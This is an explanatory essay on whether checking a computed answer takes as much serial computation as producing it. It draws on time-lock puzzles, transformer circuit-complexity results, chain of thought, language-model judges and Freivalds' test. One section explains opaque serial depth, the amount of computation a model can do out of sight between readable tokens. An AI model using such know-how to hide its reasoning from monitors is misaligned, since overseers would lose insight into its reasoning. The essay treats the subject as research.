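# Does checking a computed answer take as much serial computation as producing it?

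## What producing and checking an answer cost

Verification, in computing, means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. It often takes far less work than finding the answer. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Wei's essay on training AI systems, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives examples of this gap and some cases that lack it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

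The comparison matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because many now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers use models of the same kind to judge the answers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks. For the same total number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote over several attempts. Part of the gain from longer reasoning therefore comes from taking steps in sequence, and running more attempts in parallel does not replace it.

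If checking an answer takes as many sequential steps as producing it, an answer that took an hour of reasoning takes another hour to check, however many computers the judge has. Otherwise, checking can stay quick while solving becomes slower and more capable.

### Work and serial depth

In this section, "cost" means both work and serial depth. Work is the total number of elementary operations a computation uses. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before it, so adding processors doesn't reduce it.

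1,024 numbers can be added in pairs, with 512 additions done at once, then the 512 results added in pairs, and so on until one number remains after ten rounds. The work is 1,023 additions, and the serial depth is ten. Applying a rule to a single number 1,023 times, feeding each result back in, also takes 1,023 operations, but its serial depth is 1,023, so a second processor would not make it faster.

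Adding the same 1,024 numbers down a column, one after another, also takes 1,023 rounds. That depth comes from the method, and a better method avoids it, because the sum is the same however the numbers are grouped. A problem counts as serial only when every method that uses a feasible amount of hardware is deep. The hardware limit matters because, as Liu and colleagues explain, designers can often make a computation shallower by using exponentially more hardware, which nobody can build.

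As with producing an answer, the total work of checking one doesn't determine how many serial rounds it takes. Computing Wei's 900-digit sum and checking it take equal work, but neither takes many rounds, because hardware designers have long known how to compute all the carries in a tree.

### A chain of squarings

A small calculation will serve as the running example. Start from 5, square it, divide by 3233 and keep the remainder, then square that. Mathematicians call this repeated squaring modulo 3233. Five squarings give

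5, 25, 625, 2665, 2557, 1123.

(The square of 625 is 390,625, which is 120 times 3233 with 2665 left over.) Each value needs the one before it.

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed using chains of this kind to lock a message for a chosen length of time. Their modulus is the product of two large secret primes. They knew of no way to split the work among many computers, apart from a little parallelism within each squaring.

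Rivest tested the idea publicly in 1999 with a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, which he meant to last 35 years but which was solved after 20. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the first solver, Bernard Fabrot, used an ordinary desktop processor. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months, and that of a second team with special hardware as two months. The second team squared about twenty times faster but still had to do all 80 trillion squarings in order.

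Anyone who knows the factors of the modulus can take a shortcut. Here 3233 is 61 × 53. Squaring t times raises the starting number to the power 2^t. If the starting number shares no factor with 3233, only the remainder of 2^t after division by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120 matters. The shortcut doesn't help with five squarings, since 2^5 is only 32, but it avoids nearly all the work of a million. About twenty short steps show that the remainder is then 16, so the millionth value in the chain is the same as the fourth, 5^16 modulo 3233, which is 2557.

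That coincidence also shows a weakness of the toy example, whose squarings repeat in a loop and return to 625 by the fourteenth. Rivest and colleagues note that suitable primes and starting values rule out short loops, and that large random choices should almost always avoid them too.

The modulus 3233 is easy to factor, but nobody has published a comparable shortcut for large moduli whose factors are unknown. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states as a conjecture, called the sequential squaring assumption, that none exists. The assumption depends on the state of the art, which is changing. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents had lowered the cost of factoring moduli of about 309 digits, but that moduli at least twice as long remain secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring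 Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covers rumors of a much bigger advance, for which nobody had produced evidence by the end of November.

### What the checker receives

Suppose someone claims that squaring five times, starting from 5, gives 1123. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects such a claim, and the work it must do depends on what other information comes with the number.

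- It may receive the bare answer, 1123 and nothing else. Without the factors, the only known course is to square five times and compare. For the MIT puzzle, that means 80 trillion squarings again.
- It may receive the working, which is the whole chain from 25 to 1123. Five processors can then take one link each and test them all at the same moment. The work is still five squarings, but the wait is only one, plus a moment to combine the results.
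- It may receive a certificate, extra information that the solver builds to make checking easy. Short proofs of this sort exist for squaring chains, and with one, in the words of *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026), "checking need not repeat the T sequential steps".

Whether checking takes as much serial computation as producing the answer therefore depends on which of these the checker has. Checking the result of the same 80 trillion squarings may be as slow as computing it, or nearly instant.

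Prior knowledge can make checking easier. The maker of a time-lock puzzle knows the factors and can compute the final value quickly, so she can check a bare answer. Wei notes more generally that in competition mathematics, anyone with the answer key can easily check a final answer. In both cases someone did the hard part earlier, so the more interesting case is a checker without that prior knowledge.

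### Search problems and long calculations

The best-known theory of solving and checking concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if some procedure can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has supporting information, of polynomial length, that a procedure can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku grid of any size can be completed is in NP, and the supporting information is a completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the supporting information and solve the problem itself.

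In December 2026, it was still unknown whether every problem in NP is also in P. The month before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Theorists have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

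P versus NP is a separate question because it concerns search. A Sudoku solver faces an enormous number of possible grids, while a checker looks at only one. A long deterministic calculation involves no search, since each step determines the next, and it takes a long time only because there are many steps. Such a calculation is already in P, provided that the number of steps counts towards the size of the input. A proof of P ≠ NP would not show whether a checker can skip any of the steps. A proof of P = NP would make factoring easy in theory, which would allow a shortcut through the squaring chain, but it would leave open whether parallel computing can shorten other long calculations.

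The theory of parallel computing starts from circuits. A circuit is a wiring diagram of gates, each of which turns a few bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The circuit value problem is to find the output bit, given the diagram and the input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate after the gates that feed it. The method's work is proportional to the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through the wiring, which in some circuits includes nearly all the gates.

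The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it belongs to P and that a highly parallel translation, which takes little computation, turns any other problem in P into a case of it. A shallow method for evaluating every circuit would therefore give a shallow method for everything in P. Hardly any theorist expects one, but nobody has ruled it out. In a companion essay to their paper, Liu and colleagues write that the foundation of the serial-parallel distinction "is a belief, not a theorem". They note in the paper that these results concern the general case. Many circuits used in practice may be easy to evaluate with a shallow method. The argument that the squaring chain is serial depends on the squaring assumption, not on P-completeness.

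TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input size, and some may be threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Checking a filled Sudoku grid of any size is in TC0 because a circuit can test every row, column and box at the same time.

### Language models as judges

A language model that checks answers is called a judge. It reads the question and the candidate answer, then gives a verdict or score. A one-pass judge does this after a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers of the network. The architecture fixes the serial depth of that pass. A longer question makes the pass wider but not deeper, so a one-pass judge has the same number of layers for a chain of five squarings as for a chain of five million, and theorists commonly model what it can do as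 TC0. A reasoning judge first writes a chain of thought, computing each token from those before it. Every token requires another forward pass, so the depth grows with the length of the text. This makes a longer serial computation possible, though Liu and colleagues stress that a given model may not carry one out. Developers can also collect parallel votes, which are several independent verdicts on the same candidate, and combine them by majority or another rule, adding work but almost no depth.

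### Two forms of the claim

The claim that checking is a long serial task has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, for some tasks, the serial depth of any feasible checker must grow with the size of the task. In the strong form, checking an answer takes as much serial computation as producing it, so if the solver took T sequential steps, the checker must take about T as well.

The weak form could hold even if the strong form were badly wrong. A hypothetical checker for the MIT puzzle that needed only the square root of T steps would do about nine million squarings, which would take some twelve seconds at Fabrot's average pace. Its depth would still grow with the puzzle, as the weak form requires.

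The strong form is false as a claim about every task, because a hard Sudoku can take a long chain of dependent deductions to solve but only a few rounds to check. It is worth considering only for long calculations that involve no search, and even there the claim is incomplete unless it specifies what the checker receives. If the weak form holds for language models, there should be tasks on which one-pass judges fail no matter how many votes they cast, and on which a judge does better when it reasons first. The strong form further implies that on such tasks a judge will keep falling short until it has reasoned for about as long as the solver did.

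## The theoretical argument that checking needs serial computation

Theorems about what a transformer can compute give reason to expect one-pass judges to fail on some tasks, however many votes are taken. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes, for every position in the text, a weighted average of information from the positions up to it. A small network then processes the result for each position separately.

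### One forward pass and a chain of thought

A transformer processes all positions in a layer in parallel, so only the layers have to run in order. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do the arithmetic within each layer, including multiplication, division and adding a long list of numbers. A forward pass through a fixed number of layers can therefore be computed by a threshold circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the text, which is why theorists place it in TC0.

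The proof depends on how the model rounds its numbers. Earlier versions assumed rounding only once, after adding a whole list, while real hardware rounds after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the TC0 limit still holds with rounding at every step if the model uses fixed-point numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. If the precision is constant, the limit is tighter, and on long enough inputs the model can't tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The paper left open whether floating-point numbers of growing precision also keep a model within TC0.

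A chain of thought lifts the limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Li and colleagues use CoT[T(n)] for the class of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if it writes roughly T(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. Given enough width and precision, the class grows with T(n).

| Tokens before the answer | What the model can compute |
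|---|---|
| none | exactly TC0 |
| about log n | still only TC0 |
| about n | also everything a finite-state machine can, such as combining a long list of shuffles of five objects |
| any polynomial in n | everything in P, and anything else that circuits of polynomial size can compute |

A chain of log n tokens adds no computational power because few such chains are possible, only about n if each token is yes or no. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes more gates but hardly any more depth.

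For longer chains, the proof constructs a model that evaluates a circuit with T gates by writing the value of one gate per token. Information attached to each position in the text specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values feed it. Attention fetches those two values, and the small network combines them. The circuit can have any depth, because writing a value down makes it available to the first layer of the next pass. Extra tokens that don't hold values don't help. Li and colleagues use this to explain a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered at once.

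The construction also shows that the length of a chain of thought can differ from the serial depth of the problem. The model writes one gate at a time, even when the circuit would evaluate a thousand in parallel, so the chain can be as long as the total number of gates. A wider model can do a whole constant-depth calculation before each token, which may shorten the chain, but each token still carries only a few bits forward.

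### Arithmetic with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, using fresh random examples at each of up to a million training steps. They varied the number of layers and compared three ways of training. Some models had to give the answer at once. Others learned to write out the intermediate results first, and counted as correct only if they predicted every token of the correct chain. A control group received the intermediate results as extra targets during training but had to produce them all in a single pass. Intermediate results carry more information about a task than the answer does, and the control tested whether that alone might make training easier.

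In one task, the model had to find the combined effect of a list of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects, and the control group did little better. With a chain of thought, even shallow models solved the task. Chain of thought also beat both alternatives on the circuit value problem and on repeated squaring, by the widest margin when the model had few layers.

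The fourth task was addition modulo 7, which is in TC0. As the theory predicts, shallow models in the control group could do it in one pass for inputs of reasonable length. But models that used a chain of thought still did much better, especially on long inputs. So an improvement from written steps doesn't by itself show that a task is serial, since the steps can also make a parallel task easier to learn.

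The squaring result is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues used prime moduli below 1,000 and acknowledge that this doesn't quite meet the conditions of the squaring assumption. With a prime modulus, anyone can use the shortcut through the exponent. With numbers this small, every chain of squarings soon starts repeating, so a shallow circuit could in principle count the squarings and look up the result in a large table. The one-pass models' trouble with this task shows only that training did not find such a solution.

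### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, Liu and colleagues make the more general claim that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation is not enough.

Their definition of a serial problem is stricter than being outside TC0. They call a problem parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. The class of such problems is TC, and any problem outside it is inherently serial. Most theorists believe the shuffling task is outside TC0, but it is in TC because shuffles can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, like the 1,024 numbers in the earlier example. A one-pass judge can therefore fail on a task that is not inherently serial.

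Liu and colleagues give examples from several fields:

- Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. Predicting a given cell after many steps is P-complete.
- Colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting where they end up is as serial as computation in general.
- Choosing good actions over many steps can require working out the consequences of each step in turn.
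- A grade-school word problem has quantities that depend on other quantities, much like the gates of a circuit.

The argument is weakest for mathematics questions, because their resemblance to the circuit value problem doesn't prove that they are serial. Liu and colleagues themselves call such questions only "likely" serial. They also cite experiments. Aggarwal and Welleck found that longer reasoning beats majority voting for the same number of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy on graduate-level science questions kept rising with longer reasoning until the model ran out of room for text, while accuracy from voting levelled off. These comparisons show that longer reasoning and voting are not interchangeable, but they don't isolate the effect of serial depth. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to detect a mistake and start again, and Li and colleagues found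 that written steps help even with addition.

Liu and colleagues state several limits of the hypothesis. Like the P-completeness results behind it, it concerns only the worst case. An approximate answer may be good enough, and may be easier to compute in parallel. For problems harder than P, the total amount of computation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than its serial depth. The division between parallel and serial problems also assumes that TC is smaller than P, which has not been proved.

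That assumption deserves a little more doubt than it did a year ago, because other long-held beliefs in the field have recently been refuted. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a set of logical constraints. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, although many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. He expects more surprising algorithms. None of the results he lists settles whether TC equals P. Even a proof that they are equal might change little in practice, since the shallow circuits could be too large to build. Fortnow similarly expects that the new constraint-solving algorithm will never beat the standard practical method.

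### From solving to checking

Almost all of this concerns solving. The conclusion about checking is an inference from it, but the proof is short.

Let f be a function with a yes-or-no answer, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A checker V takes a question x and a proposed answer y, and accepts exactly when y = f(x). Now propose the answer 1 to every question. The checker accepts if f(x) is 1 and rejects if f(x) is 0, so its verdict is the answer:

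f(x) = V(x, 1)

Any checker can therefore be used as a solver with the same work and serial depth. Conversely, a solver becomes a checker with one extra comparison. The best possible checker and the best possible solver thus differ in work and serial depth by at most that comparison.

For example, suppose the question is whether the fifth value in the squaring chain is odd. The value is 1123, so the answer is yes. A checker that could tell whether "odd" is correct without doing five squarings could also answer the question without them.

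The same argument applies to imperfect judges. Suppose a judge is given a set of yes-or-no questions, each with the proposed answer "yes". It accepts 90% of the answers that are correct and rejects 90% of those that are wrong. Treating each acceptance as "yes" and each rejection as "no" gives a solver that is right 90% of the time. A shallow judge can therefore reach this accuracy only if some shallow method can answer the questions equally accurately.

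A similar argument works for short answers. If the answer has k bits, there are 2^k candidates. Run 2^k copies of the checker at the same time, one on each candidate, and read off the one that it accepts. Collecting the result takes at most about k more rounds, so

depth of solving ≤ depth of checking + k

Remainders modulo 3233 fit into 12 bits. Ignoring the shortcut that uses the factors of 3233, suppose a checker could confirm the result of a million squarings in 100 rounds. Then 3,233 copies of it, each testing a different remainder, could find the result in about 112 rounds, using the extra 12 to identify the copy that accepted. In general, if an answer has k bits and k is a fixed multiple of log n, the number of copies is polynomial in n, which counts as feasible hardware. The k extra rounds are negligible next to the depth of an inherently serial problem. Multiple-choice letters, single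 tokens and whole numbers of moderate size are all short enough for this argument to apply.

For these answers, building a solver from checkers increases total work more than serial depth. The solver in the example runs 3,233 checkers, so it may do thousands of times as much work as a single check. Checking a short answer might therefore take much less work than finding it, but nearly as much time on unlimited hardware.

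Two passages in the appendices of Liu and colleagues' paper come close to this inference. In one, they recast predicting the next token as deciding whether a given token is the correct continuation, and treat the two as the same problem. This is justified because a token is a short answer.

The other concerns value functions, which resemble judges that give scores: they estimate how much reward an agent can still expect from its current situation. Liu and colleagues construct an environment in which an agent must choose between a complicated circuit and a plain chain of gates, and earns more for reaching a deeper gate that outputs 1. If a shallow value function always came within a constant factor of the true value, it could be used to compare the circuit with chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at once. The length at which the scores begin to favor the chain would show roughly how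 deep in the circuit the 1s reach. But even a rough estimate of this depth is P-complete to compute, so no such value function exists unless TC equals P. Settling for approximate scores therefore doesn't avoid the serial computation in this environment. The environment is artificial, and the result covers only its worst cases.

### Why the proof fails for long answers

A 300-digit answer has about 10^300 possible values, too many to build a checker for each, so the proof gives no useful bound. This doesn't mean that every long answer is easy to check, though some are, such as a completed Sudoku grid.

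A long answer can be easier to check because the checker can use some parts of it to check others. Each bit of the answer is a yes-or-no question to which the one-bit proof applies. At least one bit must need as much serial computation as the whole answer, because otherwise a solver could compute all the bits in parallel and finish sooner. But a checker that sees the whole answer can use the other bits as a certificate for that one, even though the solver didn't write them for that purpose. Written working can help in the same way, because a checker can test many steps in parallel.

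### What each kind of judge can do

In the circuit value problem, the answer is a single bit, so checking a proposed output is as hard as computing it. If a one-pass judge could check every circuit correctly, all of P would be in TC0, which hardly any theorists think is possible. The same holds for every P-complete problem with a yes-or-no answer.

Taking the majority of many parallel votes doesn't change this. Suppose a judge's verdicts are partly random, and on every input it is right at least 60% of the time. With 35 independent votes for each bit of the input, the chance that the majority is wrong about a given input of n bits is less than 1 in 2^n. There are 2^n inputs of that length, so at least one fixed choice of the random numbers makes the majority right about all of them. Adding a threshold gate to count the votes gives a constant-depth circuit that solves the problem. Liu and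 colleagues use this standard argument for diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, and it applies equally to judges. So if the problem is outside TC0, every one-pass judge must be right less than 60% of the time on some inputs, and extra votes can't be relied on to correct it there.

A reasoning judge has no such limit. It can use Li and colleagues' construction to evaluate a circuit of T gates in about T tokens, then compare the result with the proposed answer. On a P-complete problem, however, its chain of thought must grow faster than any fixed power of log n, assuming again that polynomial-size circuits with depth bounded by a power of log n can't solve every problem in P. Each token adds a constant amount of depth, so a chain that grew more slowly would keep the whole process within TC.

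If TC is smaller than P, this establishes the weak form of the claim for bare, short answers. The strong form holds only in a qualified sense, because the proofs compare the best possible checker with the best possible solver. A real solver may have taken a million steps when ten thousand would have been enough, and the checker has to match only the ten thousand. The proofs also don't establish how deep the best method is. Even if TC is smaller than P, some P-complete problems could have a depth of, for example, the square root of n, which is far less than the length of the obvious calculation.

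### How much a real model can compute silently

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they can't be used to work out how long a calculation an actual model can do in one pass. Counting layers gives a poor estimate, because each layer performs many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a better measure, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between points that people can interpret, usually the tokens it reads and writes. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, as does applying a simple function to one number. Adding up 1,024 numbers has a depth of ten, because pairs can be added in parallel, which halves how many numbers remain at each step.

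Strictly, the measure refers to the shallowest circuit of feasible size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the network's own structure. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 for the smallest, with a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The formula for the largest is

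11,322 + 20 × log2(T)

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations. (The bound grows slightly, where TC0 has constant depth, because these circuits can combine only two numbers at a time.)

An upper bound can rule out some calculations, but it can't show that a model is able to do the rest. If the squaring assumption holds, the largest Gemma 3 model would need about seven billion forward passes to do the 80 trillion squarings of the MIT puzzle, even if every operation on the longest path were a complete squaring. The bound easily allows the chain of five squarings, but the model may still be unable to do them in a single forward pass.

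Newer models have somewhat higher bounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The comparable figure for the largest Gemma 3 is 14,856, which takes into account that automatic calculations come out about 28% higher than those done by hand. Other designs could raise the bound far more. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the network instead of writing a token, and their opaque depth grows each time they do. A judge built this way could check a long serial calculation without writing out any reasoning.

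For DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of tokens over many passes, the bound is 23,571 if people can interpret the intermediate drafts and the internal signals passed along with them, and 608,016 if they can't. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses a simpler rule that counts any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time as interpretable, even if the tokens are not in a human language. Under that rule, language diffusion models would have high opaque depth. But many passes don't guarantee much serial computation. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model stays within TC0 even with unlimited passes if a single pass is in TC0, the output has a fixed size and the network has learned its standard training objective well. Their theorem may not cover DiffusionGemma, because its output can be long.

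### Capacity and training

All these results concern what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. Li and colleagues' construction also allows different weights for each input length, whereas a real judge has to use one set for all inputs. In their experiments, the models learned from hand-designed chains of thought. The experiments show that training can find a serial procedure when the examples spell it out, but they don't show whether a judge that learns only from correct verdicts would find one.

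Liu and colleagues report that they found no theorems about which solutions training produces and could not prove any themselves. They cite studies of reinforcement learning that suggest language models learn both fast, unreliable shortcuts and slower, more general procedures. They take this to mean that a model falls back on the shortcuts when its reasoning budget is too small.

A judge that fails on long calculations in one pass may lack the depth to check them, or it may never have learned the procedure. If it still fails on the same calculations after writing a long enough chain of thought, lack of depth alone does not explain the failure.

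## Checking an answer alone when the costs differ

Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question takes essentially as much total work and serial depth as finding it. This depends on the answer being short and on the question having only one correct answer. When a task lacks one of these features, as many do, checking can take far less computation than solving, or far more, even if the checker receives only the answer.

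### Factors and filled grids

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Weis found them using Anthropic's model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit factors. The school method needs about 18,000 products of single digits, which a laptop can do in far less than a second. The last three digits can be checked by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 ends in 391, as the challenge number does.

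Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, so a better algorithm could narrow the gap. Weis's record came from coordinating a lot of computing capacity, as Newsroom America reported, and didn't depend on a better algorithm. The rumors of a factoring breakthrough began with Aaronson's remarks about unpublished results. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result he had heard about concerns lattice problems, a different family from factoring, and requires a quantum computer.

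Language models are also better at checking factorizations than at producing them. In *Networks of Networks*, Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, to factor products of two three-digit primes. It succeeded 3.7% of the time. When judging proposed factorizations, it was right about 90% of the time, with a true positive rate of 97% and a true negative rate of 90%. But when nearly all the candidates are wrong, most of those the judge accepts will be wrong too. At that success rate, 1,000 attempts would include 37 correct answers, and the judge would accept about 36 of them along with about 96 wrong ones. Davis and colleagues report 36.6% accuracy when the judge chose among ten attempts, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because ten independent attempts would include a correct one at most about 31% of the time.

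Checking a filled Sudoku grid also takes little computation. A standard grid has 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and the two digits in each pair must differ. A checker can compare all 810 pairs and match the grid against the printed clues at the same time, then combine the results in ten rounds of two-input gates. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for filling in grids of arbitrary size.

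### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B means pairing each row of A with each column of B, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For square matrices with n rows, this takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to use random numbers to check a claimed product C in about n² operations.

The checker picks a list r of n random bits. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Because A(Br) = (AB)r, the two always agree if C is the correct product, so if they differ, C is wrong.

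For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose someone claims that the last entry is 51. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

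The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it whenever the second bit of r is 1, which is half the time.

A single trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong. For any wrong entry, the possible lists form pairs that differ only in the bit for that entry's column. Changing that bit changes the gap between the two results in the entry's row by the size of the entry's error. The gap can't be zero for both lists, so at least one list in each pair exposes the mistake.

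Each trial has at least an even chance of catching a wrong product and never rejects a correct one, so twenty independent trials miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. A one-pass judge on a problem outside TC0 has no such guarantee. The random bits must stay secret until the claimed product is fixed, since someone who knew them could choose errors that cancel out.

Each trial multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 10,000, twenty trials take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the school method of multiplying.

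Faster multiplication methods exist. If the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest achievable power of n, had turned out to be 2, multiplying would have taken hardly more work than checking. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4 rules this out, because it includes a lower bound for every method. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate proof-checking programs accepted a fresh build of the computer version of the proof. For large enough matrices, then, Freivalds' test needs less work than any possible method of multiplying. But the theorem guarantees an advantage that grows only as the fourth root of n. That root is 10 when n is 10,000, so running the test twenty times would cancel the advantage. In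 practice the test saves more, because the fast methods people use need about n^2.81 operations.

### What a long answer gives the checker

The factors, the filled grid and the matrix product each contain many digits, which must satisfy a relation specified in the question. The checker can test that relation without knowing how anyone found the answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives another example, in which a calculus student can check a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, even if the solution was a lucky guess.

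Shortening the answer removes this advantage. If the question is only whether a Sudoku grid can be completed, the answer "yes" gives the checker nothing to test. "No" is often harder to check, since even a solver who has found no solution may not know whether the search was thorough enough.

But a long answer doesn't always take little computation to check. The final value in the MIT time-lock puzzle has hundreds of digits, but there is no known way to check it without the factors of the modulus except to repeat the whole chain of squarings. There may also be nothing to check an answer against. When Davis and colleagues asked models to guess a secret number and gave the guesses to a judge, the judge did no better than chance, as expected.

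### Less work or less depth

Freivalds' test takes less total work than multiplying the matrices, but it doesn't reduce serial depth. With enough processors, two matrices with 1,024 rows can be multiplied in about eleven rounds, one for all the products and ten to add them in pairs. The test takes about twice as many rounds because it must multiply B by r before it can multiply A by the result. It needs only about a million processors, while direct multiplication needs about a billion. Factoring and Sudoku are also weak evidence about depth, since many machines can share the search.

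A better example for serial depth is finding square roots modulo a prime. The square root of 2 modulo 103 is 38, because 38² is 1444, which is 14 × 103 + 2. When a prime p leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4, a standard formula finds the root of any number that has one, by raising it to the power (p + 1)/4. In this case the power is 26, and the calculation goes

2, 8, 64, 55, 38.

Each value is the square of the one before, doubled in the first and third steps, and reduced modulo 103. Finding the root this way takes four squarings in a row, and checking it takes one. For a 300-digit prime, checking still takes one squaring, but finding the root takes about a thousand in a row, and nobody knows how to shorten the chain much with a feasible number of processors. So the strong form of the claim fails for this calculation, even though it involves no search and the checker gets only the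 answer.

The weak form can still hold for a longer version of the same task. Suppose the solver takes T roots in a row, with a simple reversible scrambling step between them so that nobody can merge them into one. Producing the answer takes about 1,000 × T squarings. A checker can work backwards from the answer in about T squarings, which is a thousand times faster, but the checking time still grows with T.

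### Easy to produce, hard to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people draw too general a lesson from P versus NP. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the familiar intuition is only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will halt and then does the opposite.

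This is consistent with the earlier proof that one extra comparison turns a solver into a checker, because that proof is for problems with a single correct answer. Here a solver outputs one of many halting programs, and if the candidate is a different program, comparing the two doesn't show whether the candidate halts.

The halting problem is impossible to solve in general, but a version with a time limit also shows that checking can take more serial computation than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts within a million steps. The only general way to check whether an arbitrary program does so is to run it for up to a million steps, one after another. With a limit of T steps, this checking problem is P-complete if T counts towards the size of the input.

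Checking can also take more computation than producing when the problem involves factoring. A producer can make a 600-digit number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If the producer gives only the product and leaves out the primes, the checker may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two.

Wei gives an example from outside computing, a proposed diet of bison and broccoli. Suggesting the diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Recruiting more volunteers would make the result more precise but wouldn't shorten the study.

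### Refusing unclear answers

A commenter on Wentworth's argument replied that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. Suppose the task is to build a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A builder can easily make a twelve-inch pile. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program whose behavior is unclear.

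Another commenter suggested a simple checker of this kind that accepts only programs with no loops or recursive calls. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects many that halt. In the terms used for judges, its true negative rate is 100% and its true positive rate is low.

Refusing an answer helps the checker only if the producer can find another correct answer that is easier to check. The circuit value problem has only one correct output bit. If the checker can't tell whether the bit is correct, asking for a different one doesn't help, though asking for supporting information might.

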